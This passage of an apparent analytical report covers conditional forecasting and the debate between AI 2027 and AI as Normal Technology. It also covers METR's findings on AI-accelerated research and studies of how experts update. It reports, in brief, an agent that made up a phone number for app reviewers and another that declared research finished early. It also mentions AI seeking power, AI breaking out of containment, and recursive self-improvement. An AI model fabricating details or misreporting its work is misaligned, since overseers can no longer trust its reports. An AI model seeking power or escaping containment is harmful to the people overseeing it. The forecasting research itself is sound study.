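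Neither Nora nor Omar believes the 29%, though. Using Nora's 20%, the expected reduction is only 3%, and using Omar's 40%, it's 23%. The published figure is best read as the estimate of an outsider who doesn't know whom to trust about C. If Omar also gave C a 20% chance, and his forecast would move to 0.5% or 1.125% depending on C, VOD would be slightly negative. This fits the earlier result that people need to disagree about the crux to expect a smaller gap in percentage points.

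You can also calculate one person's VOI using the other's P(C). If Omar is right that C has a 40% chance, Nora's expected gain nearly doubles, to 0.023. A large difference like this suggests an opportunity to bet, because Omar expects Nora to be more surprised than she expects to be.

These formulas assume that a person's answers are consistent with each other. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters to revise inconsistent answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, by Rajashree Agrawal and a co-author, recommends keeping them and treating the inconsistency as a sign that the question was informative. That is reasonable in a conversation, but in a survey it would also favor questions that people found confusing.

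### What the interviews produced

McCaslin and colleagues had 75 questions, too many to ask busy people to forecast carefully. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction from AI at around 1% or less, first spent about a minute on each. The researchers then shortened the list using these quick forecasts and their colleagues' guesses about what worried experts would say. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven worried experts answered a few each. In the end, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

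Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The table shows the superforecasters' top five questions and the experts' top two, ranked by average share of maximum VOI.

| Question | Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
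|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI keeps many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
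| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI is judged to be aligned (to pursue the goals people intend) | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The ranking means little because no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group, and each of the superforecasters' top two scores was due to a single respondent. On the question about voting and movement, one person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while three of the other seven respondents wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

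The screening wasn't reliable either. The superforecasters' top question had failed the screening, and the researchers added it back in a later survey. A question they had picked at random from the bottom half as a check ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

The ninefold advantage is more reliable because it averages over many questions. Without the question about voting and movement, the published averages still give a ratio of about seven. But the eight people who rated the questions had also helped to select them, which favors the interview questions. The platforms weren't trying to find informative questions, and the comparison set included some about AI playing chess and making movies. The experts rated only two platform questions, and one of them, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, ranked third of the 13 they saw. So the study gives some reason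 to think that deliberately searching for cruxes works better than using popular questions, at least for skeptical superforecasters, but it can't show which cruxes matter most to experts or superforecasters in general.

Separate scores also don't show how informative several questions are together. Two warning signs might have the same cause, in which case the second adds little. Seven superforecasters therefore gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Their average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Two of the seven had also raised their overall forecasts about fourfold since the previous summer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether recent events or thinking through the scenarios had caused this.

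### Expected updates and red flags

A red flag is a development that would greatly change a belief if it happened, however unlikely it is. Red flags often rank low on VOI. The family should be far more worried about a fire if the smoke alarm goes off tonight, but on average they would learn very little by staying up to listen for the alarm. They would probably learn more by having an electrician check the wiring.

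VOI accounts for both possible answers to a question and how likely each is, so it is more useful than a list of red flags for deciding what to research or forecast. The list is more useful for deciding what to monitor and what emergency plans to make. It may also be easier to agree on, because a sceptic can accept that an event would be alarming without accepting that it's likely.

An improbable event can still have a high VOI if it accounts for much of the risk someone sees. For example, the superforecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened gets half of their 0.1% from that event, because a 0.5% chance of the event times a 10% chance of extinction is 0.05%. Their forecast would therefore halve if the event didn't happen.

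### Cheaper ways to generate questions

The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could help write or filter questions. Agrawal and a co-author tried this at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote cruxes for a hard question, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them by making forecasts. People also judged cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had trained for the task, without knowing which cruxes came from the model. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative. The test was very small, but the model was also far weaker than those available now.

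Another approach starts from arguments people have already made. *Why They Disagree* breaks the opposing views of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises to find the main points of contention. Somebody would still have to turn these points into questions with dates and resolution criteria, which may not be possible for disputes about definitions or morals.

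Rating questions may be a bigger bottleneck than writing them, though. Experts in the Conditional Trees project were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. A model that produces a thousand candidate questions adds to the rating work unless it can also predict which ones people would find informative.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* also suggests asking each person to fill in the other's tree. One person may treat two questions as nearly the same because both depend on how competent institutions are, while the other sees them as separate. Giving both people the same list of questions could hide that difference.

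### Conditional questions on platforms and markets

Many people can answer a conditional question at once on a forecasting platform. McCaslin and colleagues posted some of their questions on Manifold, including pairs about extinction, with one conditional on a crux happening and the other on it not happening.

In a conditional market, Ruth might pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the tunnel opens, on the condition that the pilot bore is finished by 2030. If it isn't, the market voids the trade and Ruth gets her $40 back. The price should reflect how likely traders think the tunnel is to open if the bore is finished by 2030. Platforms that award points rather than money can do something similar by scoring only the forecasts whose condition came true.

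Few people have a reason to trade when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a trader is sure that a $40 ticket is worth $50. If the condition is certain to be met, the expected profit is $10. If it has a 5% chance, the expected profit is 50 cents, and the trader may have to leave $40 in the market for years. Over four years, the same $40 in a savings account paying 2% would earn more than six times as much. Mistaken prices can therefore persist, and red flags are especially hard to price this way.

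Dividing the prices in two ordinary markets gives a conditional probability, but small pricing errors can change it greatly. If a ticket on the condition costs $5 and a ticket on both the condition and the outcome costs $2, the implied conditional probability is 40%. If the second price is off by $1, the result is 20% or 60%.

Even an accurate conditional probability may not show what the condition would cause. Suppose the owners of old dams make repairs when they find a deep crack and not otherwise. Cracked dams fail 30% of the time without repairs and 10% of the time with them, while sound dams fail 1% of the time. Traders would correctly give a dam a 10% chance of failing if the owners repair it and 1% if they don't. Someone who read these prices as advice would conclude that repairs are dangerous, although they cut a cracked dam's risk by two thirds.

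Forecasts about AI can also mix an event's effects with what the event would reveal about the world. A new safety law might reduce the risk from AI, but its passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took such signals into account, so the forecasts don't show whether participants thought the law itself would help. In the Conditional Trees study, the superforecasters were less worried, on average, when they assumed that no aligned advanced AI would exist by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suspect they took this to mean there would probably be no advanced AI at all.

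An event can be good evidence about an outcome without causing it, so forecasters who only want to agree on what to believe don't need to establish causation. To help choose a policy, they need to ask separately about its effect, with other circumstances held fixed. A market's organizers could also have a few of the decisions made by lottery, because a repair ordered by lottery reveals nothing about the condition of the dam. But nobody can use a lottery to decide whether two great powers go to war or whether an AI kills a million people.

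## What would settle the dispute over how fast AI will change the world?

In April 2025, two groups published very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It predicts that the big economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Both groups have since tried to work out what evidence would show which account is right.

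The two sides disagree about whether AI can automate its own research and keep accelerating, and about whether the resulting systems could do well in the rest of the world without years of practice there. The *AI 2027* scenario requires both. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance of automated AI research by 2030 and, if it happens, a 10% chance of rapid transformation. The sceptic's forecast for both is 3%. Evidence that raised the 30% to 80% would raise this forecast only to 8%, so even very strong evidence from inside AI companies could leave the sceptic doubting that the rest of the world will change quickly.

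### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 both groups signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had brought them together and written the first draft. Its main conditional agreement, which opened this report, is that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. But they think their framework might survive if strong AGI arrived more gradually, through long contact with the real world.

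Both sides also agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates part of a job, people will move to the parts it can't do, and the parts that are still slow will hold back the rest. Industries will hand over tasks only as they come to trust AI with them. The *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it spends a long time matching top humans at most but not all jobs.

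Strong AGI comes too late to be a useful condition, because its arrival would be most of the transformation that the two sides are arguing about. Ada and Ben could just as easily agree that the dam was weak if it collapses, but that wouldn't help them settle their dispute beforehand.

Their expectations for the years before 2029 were nearly the same. They thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that the leading companies were using. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely agreed with this, since their median forecasts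 for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

This list is roughly what came out of the July 2025 workshop instead of strong disagreements.

When two views predict nearly the same things, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so early evidence is weak. Suppose one view gives AI an 80% chance of mastering today's benchmarks by 2028 and the other gives it 70%. If it happens, an undecided observer's confidence in the first view would rise from 50% to 53%. Ten independent results like this would raise it to 79%, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten of them would be much weaker evidence.

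The two sides also disagree about what mastering a benchmark would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could beat every human at fixing the software bugs in a test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.

An agreement that something probably won't happen can hide a large disagreement. If Kokotajlo had given AI a 40% chance of discovering new science by early 2029 and Narayanan had given it 4%, both could have signed a statement that it was unlikely. Yet if it happened, it would favor Kokotajlo's view by a likelihood ratio of 10. These numbers are invented, because the signatories didn't publish any. People can expect a question to narrow the gap between them in percentage points only if they disagree about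 the answer, so the workshop might have done better to look for events that everyone considered unlikely but gave very different probabilities.

### What would move Narayanan

Narayanan had already given some fairly specific answers in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who was then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he argues that AI has to learn the unusual cases in a job by doing that job in real organizations. This takes time, and people may not want to be the ones it practices on. Cotra thinks AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations, and then pick up each real job quickly. Narayanan agreed that several developments would count against his view:

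- **Transfer.** AI learns a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a lab. His examples include driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- **Reliable errands.** A small team builds an agent that can be trusted with shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.
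- **A general assistant.** By 2025 or 2026, people can buy an assistant that sends emails and books flights well enough that he would want to use it.
- **Authority inside AI companies.** Companies let AI act as a team leader, handle procurement and move large sums of money.

These are better conditions than strong AGI because people could observe them years earlier. The last one would be evidence that AI was taking over work inside AI companies, while the others are mostly about whether AI works well outside them. Narayanan didn't put numbers on them, though. He said a general assistant would "significantly change" his evaluation, but he didn't say by how much. The assistant also has to be one he would want to use, so nobody else can say for certain whether that condition has been met.

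Narayanan might not mind this looseness much, because he thinks the clear yes-or-no questions forecasters usually want are too narrow. He would rather take two worldviews, collect a set of indicators and predictions for each, and have people judge which worldview fits the facts better. No single question on a forecasting platform could test his speed limit, but he thinks a set of indicators could. Using several indicators would stop one odd result or badly worded question from deciding the matter. It would also give each side many chances to judge in its own favor, unless the two sides chose the judges and the indicators before seeing the results.

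Cotra asked most of these questions, and Narayanan didn't ask her what would change her mind. She did say she thinks the bottleneck is that AI is still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. In her view, fixing those weaknesses might make it reliable without huge amounts of practice. But she had looked for a repeatable test of fast learning and hadn't found a good one, since it's hard to be sure that a model doesn't already know what it appears to be learning. Narayanan suggested teaching a model a language from a phrasebook, but they agreed that the existing attempt was unsatisfying because the model hadn't become fluent.

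### What would move the *AI 2027* authors

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has mostly answered this question with a model that uses measurements to predict dates. It has also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

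The project's model originally relied on time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to predict when an AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knows what time horizon AI would have reached by then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other indicators, AI revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

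They prefer the second method, which estimates how quickly the extra speed from AI doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. With a doubling time of six months, it would reach 4 after eighteen months, making engineers five times as fast. Lifland and colleagues continue the trend until it reaches the level at which they think human engineers would no longer be needed.

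This is more exact than anything Narayanan offered, since anyone can put in a new measurement and see how far the date moves. But slow progress only delays the takeoff that *AI 2027* forecasts, and a sceptic would want to know what evidence would overturn the forecast that one will happen at all.

A surprising event can similarly count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions without counting much against their thesis. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the core of the thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not any particular impact. Their clearest concession, which the joint article quotes, is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. They don't expect RSI to produce superintelligence, because they think obstacles in the outside world would remain. But they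 say they are more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved, without saying how much more likely.

### Why better data might not be enough

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had hosted the July 2025 workshop, and its report describes why the participants found the dispute so hard to pin down. According to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, people often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how AI research works:

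- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the research and speeds it up by 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but each further improvement takes so much effort that capabilities level off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some activities, such as coding, and the ones it can't automate limit the overall pace.
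- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Making 80% of the work a hundred times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of only 4.8, and even doing that 80% instantly would give a factor of 5.

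The four pictures can look alike for a long time. A company whose research had doubled in speed might be at the start of an explosion, or at the limit that Amdahl's law sets when AI can do half the work and people have to do the rest. A second doubling would be much more informative than the first, but it might leave little time to act.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because people on each side can dismiss contrary evidence as reflecting a temporary problem or trend. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Likewise, when AI automates more research tasks, one person sees momentum, and another thinks AI has finished the easy tasks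 and will soon stall. Ada and Ben had the same problem with the sensor on the dam, because each could doubt the readings instead of the forecast.

This seems right to me as a description, but people can make such explanations testable as well.

Someone who blames the software for a model's inability to use a mouse can say when they expect better software to fix the problem. If that software arrives and the model still fails, they can no longer blame the software.

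The participants still wanted better data and proposed indicators to collect. Toner and colleagues marked the first two indicators in the table as feasible and especially valuable.

| Indicator | What it could help decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | Whether AI is nearing research projects that take people months | Tests mostly use tidy, well-defined tasks |
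| Pace of improvement in AI training methods | Whether automation is speeding up research | Companies hold most of the data |
| Success at messy tasks | Whether good test results carry over to real work | Few good measures exist |
| Learning new skills on the job | How much real-world practice AI needs | Few good measures exist |
| Size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI | How far companies trust it | It may lag behind what AI can do |
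| New kinds of work for human researchers | Whether the pie is expanding | Companies may not share it |

They also rank research skills from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Evidence of progress in those might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through the lower two.

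Even full automation of AI research would not settle the dispute over how fast AI will change the rest of the world. Some participants thought it obvious that AI this capable would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or would have to run one slow experiment after another, as human experts do. In that case, change everywhere else would lag behind change inside AI companies.

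### What had happened by December 2026

One shared expectation failed more than two years early, at least in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using about three hours of computing per problem on average. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. An expert who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof used a completely new construction. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

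The joint article had no resolution criteria, so people can still argue about whether mathematics is science and whether a proof with a human partner is independent. Both sides had expected AI not to do this, so neither can claim to have predicted it. The side that thought it more likely should gain credibility, but without stated probabilities nobody can say how much. Narayanan and Kapoor can also fairly point out that a proof can be checked without any contact with the messy real world, which is what their speed limit is about.

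In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved famous mathematical problems. He thinks this has now happened, and he complains that people keep replacing each trigger for worry with a new one. People mostly stated the old triggers in conversation, which makes them easy to replace.

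The evidence that changed the most forecasts came from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as of October 2026 as it had been a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

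This is close to the view inside AI companies that Cotra had asked Narayanan to imagine. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions sceptics who objected to the redactions or thought Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing better explained its progress. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. By August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor already expected rapid progress on work that is easy to check, but didn't expect it to lead to general self-improvement. They can therefore accept METR's number without conceding much or having to invent an explanation afterwards.

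Tests of less tidy work gave very different results. In a "shadow evaluation" described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues asked AI agents to answer the central research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. According to R&D World, each agent had $3,000 to spend and used less than half, and one declared its work finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewing tool had recommended rejecting the paper. A later run with another model spent its whole budget in about two days and also failed. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew the work was written by AI.

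Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar with newer models. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task taken from its own work. The models tended to stop at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings, though two of them matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

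The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct case against an explosion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the idea, each unit of progress leads to r further units. If r is below 1, total progress is 1 / (1 − r) times the original, so an r between 0.1 and 0.2 adds only 11% to 25%. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. METR's later estimate suggests a larger contribution from AI, but a speed-up at one moment doesn't show whether r is close to 1.

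In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added figures from inside OpenAI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable figures, so the two most striking pieces of evidence come from different companies and measure different things.

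### Who moved

Events after April 2025 and improvements to the forecasting model first pushed the *AI 2027* dates back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought them forward, and METR's report brought them forward much further. The table's rows use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
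| November 2025 | Median for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explain the last change. They take METR's findings to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

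In one method, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, much as Ruth and Sam counted only the futures with a finished pilot bore. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the model had assigned the evidence such a low probability, the remaining futures come from its least reliable part. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong somewhere, but they hadn't worked out where.

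The size of their update also depends on how much weight a single estimate deserves. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the low end of METR's range for the speed-up is about what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. Zvi updated only a little. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. If they had expected roughly this result, conservation of expected evidence required them to update before seeing it.

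Narayanan and Kapoor held their position through August 2026, before METR's report came out. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, and one from August arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research.

Narayanan had some reason to change his view under his own conditions, but not an overwhelming one. In April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reported that an agent had built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review. This cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on repeatedly checking the app's status. The agent also forgot where its login details were and made up a phone number for the reviewers, and one of these errors needed a person to step in. The agent completed a real errand, at high expense, which is close to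 what Cotra had described, but few couples would trust an agent that makes up phone numbers to plan their wedding.

The research tests are evidence against easy transfer to messy work. METR's main finding is about the speed of research, and AI could speed up research a great deal without AI companies giving it authority over tasks such as procurement.

The joint article's signatories had also promised to work on metrics that would distinguish their two predicted futures, but they don't seem to have published any together yet. The iPhone test belongs to CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project whose 17 founding researchers have varied expectations about AI. They include Narayanan and Kapoor, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027*.

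The November forecasts may have revealed a strong disagreement about the near future, which the workshop couldn't find. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the joint article's expectation that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Suppose one view gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the other gives it 5%. An observer who started at 50% on each view would move to 93% on the first if it arrived by then and to 24% if it didn't. The same observer would have moved by three percentage points if AI had mastered the benchmarks.

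Somebody would still have to decide whether a superhuman AI researcher had arrived. Lifland and colleagues roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so the two sides would need to agree on a substitute test that outsiders could check. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but its authors are urging companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, what has happened by the end of 2027 will settle very little, much as a conditional market returns everyone's money when its condition isn't met.

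## Do people update as they said they would?

Few of the conditions people have set for changing their minds about AI are both precise enough and old enough to show whether anyone keeps to them. Better evidence comes from politics and psychology, where researchers recorded what people expected and went back to them once the results were known.

### What the experts' own numbers required

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of elections, economic growth and other political events. His 2005 book about the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, is best known for finding that the experts barely did better than giving every possible outcome the same chance. Tetlock also checked how far the experts changed their minds when events surprised them. Collins reviews the results in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

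Researchers can check whether an expert updated as promised by comparing the expert's actual change in confidence with the change Bayes's rule requires. The required change depends on three numbers: how confident the expert is in their own view, how likely an event is if that view is right, and how likely it is if a rival view is right. Suppose Vera is 80% confident in a theory that Quebec is heading for independence. She gives the separatists a 70% chance of winning the next referendum if her theory is right and a 20% chance if the rival theory is right. If the separatists lose, the likelihood ratio is 0.375, because a loss had a 30% chance under her theory and an 80% chance under the rival one. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1, which lowers her confidence from 80% to 60%. A separatist win should raise it to 93%.

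Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs to foxes, using Isaiah Berlin's terms. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes know many smaller things, distrust grand theories and combine evidence that may conflict. When a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In Vera's place, a typical fox would have ended up at about 68% and a typical hedgehog at about 76%.

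Part of the trouble was that few experts considered the rival view unless somebody asked about it. Vera's overall forecast of a separatist win should be 60%, because she gives 80% weight to her own view, which implies a 70% chance, and 20% weight to the rival view, which implies a 20% chance. But Tetlock's experts almost always forecast as if their own view were correct, which in Vera's case would give 70%. Someone who forecasts this way may notice that a loss was unlikely under their own view, but they can't tell how strongly it counts against that view because they haven't asked how likely it was under the rival one.

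### How they explained their misses

Experts whose forecasts failed had several ways of holding on to the view behind them:

- It almost happened. In the real referendum of 1995, the separatists lost with 49.4% of the vote, so someone who had predicted a win could say that the theory was nearly right.
- It will happen later. Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. But the hedgehogs had very different ideologies, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run too.
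- Something outside the theory got in the way. A theory about why a government is stable might be sound even if an assassination brought that government down.
- It was the right mistake to make. An expert who warned of a war that never came could say it was better to be safe than sorry.
- Nobody can predict politics. Experts who began the study confident in their forecasting sounded by the end like people who doubted that forecasting had any value.

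Any of these may be true in a given case, but even then it may not justify leaving a belief unchanged. The experts also applied them unevenly. Many excused their own near misses, but Collins notes that almost nobody made the same excuse for other people's failed predictions. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, the hedgehogs' forecasts still scored worse than the foxes'.

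Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less. A small memory error can make someone update much less than they agreed to. If Vera remembers giving the separatists' loss a 50% chance under her theory, rather than 30%, she will calculate that her confidence should fall to 71% instead of 60%. She could do the arithmetic correctly and sincerely believe that she had updated as she said she would.

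Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. When the experts scaled their answers back down to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. A conditional tree with many vivid branches may therefore distort the forecasts of the people most willing to act on the results.

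Tetlock's figures for updating don't quite show that hedgehogs fail to update as they said they would. As Collins points out, the experts were filling in a survey, probably without much thought and with little at stake, so the probabilities they gave may not have been worth defending. In the example, the 60% comes from applying Bayes's rule to Vera's other answers. She never said she would drop to that number, and she might have given a different one if asked.

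### Asking people directly

In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) showed psychologists summaries of three of the well-known psychology experiments that other researchers were about to repeat with much larger samples. Before the new results were public, the psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. An effect was trivial if it was smaller than 0.1 on a standard scale, where 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by one standard deviation.

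Some of the psychologists, chosen at random, also read the plan for the repeat study and said what they would believe after each of six possible results, from a small effect in the wrong direction to a huge one in the right direction. The real result usually fell between two of these, so McDiarmid interpolated. If someone expected to be 40% confident after a result of 0.2 and 60% confident after a result of 0.6, their prediction for a result of 0.5 was 55%.

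Twelve to eighteen months later, the psychologists read the real results and gave new probabilities. McDiarmid reminded them of the original experiments but not of their own earlier answers. The analysis covers 1,096 people.

McDiarmid calculated how far each person should have updated by turning their starting answers into a bell curve and combining it with the new data, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. In the dissertation's example, a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25, with an 85% chance that the effect is more than trivial. The repeat study finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The combined estimate is about 0.07, and the chance of a more than trivial effect falls to 27%.

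The table shows the average probabilities, split by whether this model implied that people should lose or gain confidence.

| | Starting belief | Predicted belief | Actual belief | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should lose confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Should gain confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

People changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted, though McDiarmid had expected them to change less. The difference was about 3 points when the new evidence went against the original finding and about 10 points when it supported it. The project also led to an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which concluded that the psychologists updated about as much as they had predicted. They were good at predicting how their beliefs would change, as UC Merced reports in *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021). Neither version found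 the shortfall in updating that Tetlock's work might lead one to expect.

These are averages, though, and an average can match the prediction even when individuals don't update as they said they would. If two people both predict that they will move to 30%, but one ends up at 10% and the other at 50%, their average is still 30%.

The psychologists still updated much less than the model. Their beliefs moved about 60% as far as the model's when they should have lost confidence and about 40% as far when they should have gained it. The 60% is almost the same as Tetlock's figure for foxes, but the comparison is rough because Tetlock took the strength of the evidence from the experts' own probabilities, while McDiarmid took it from the statistics of the repeat study. The psychologists' predictions were also far from the model's answer (31% against 5%), so they could keep to those predictions and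 still update much too little. Some of Tetlock's experts might have done the same if he had asked them for a prediction.

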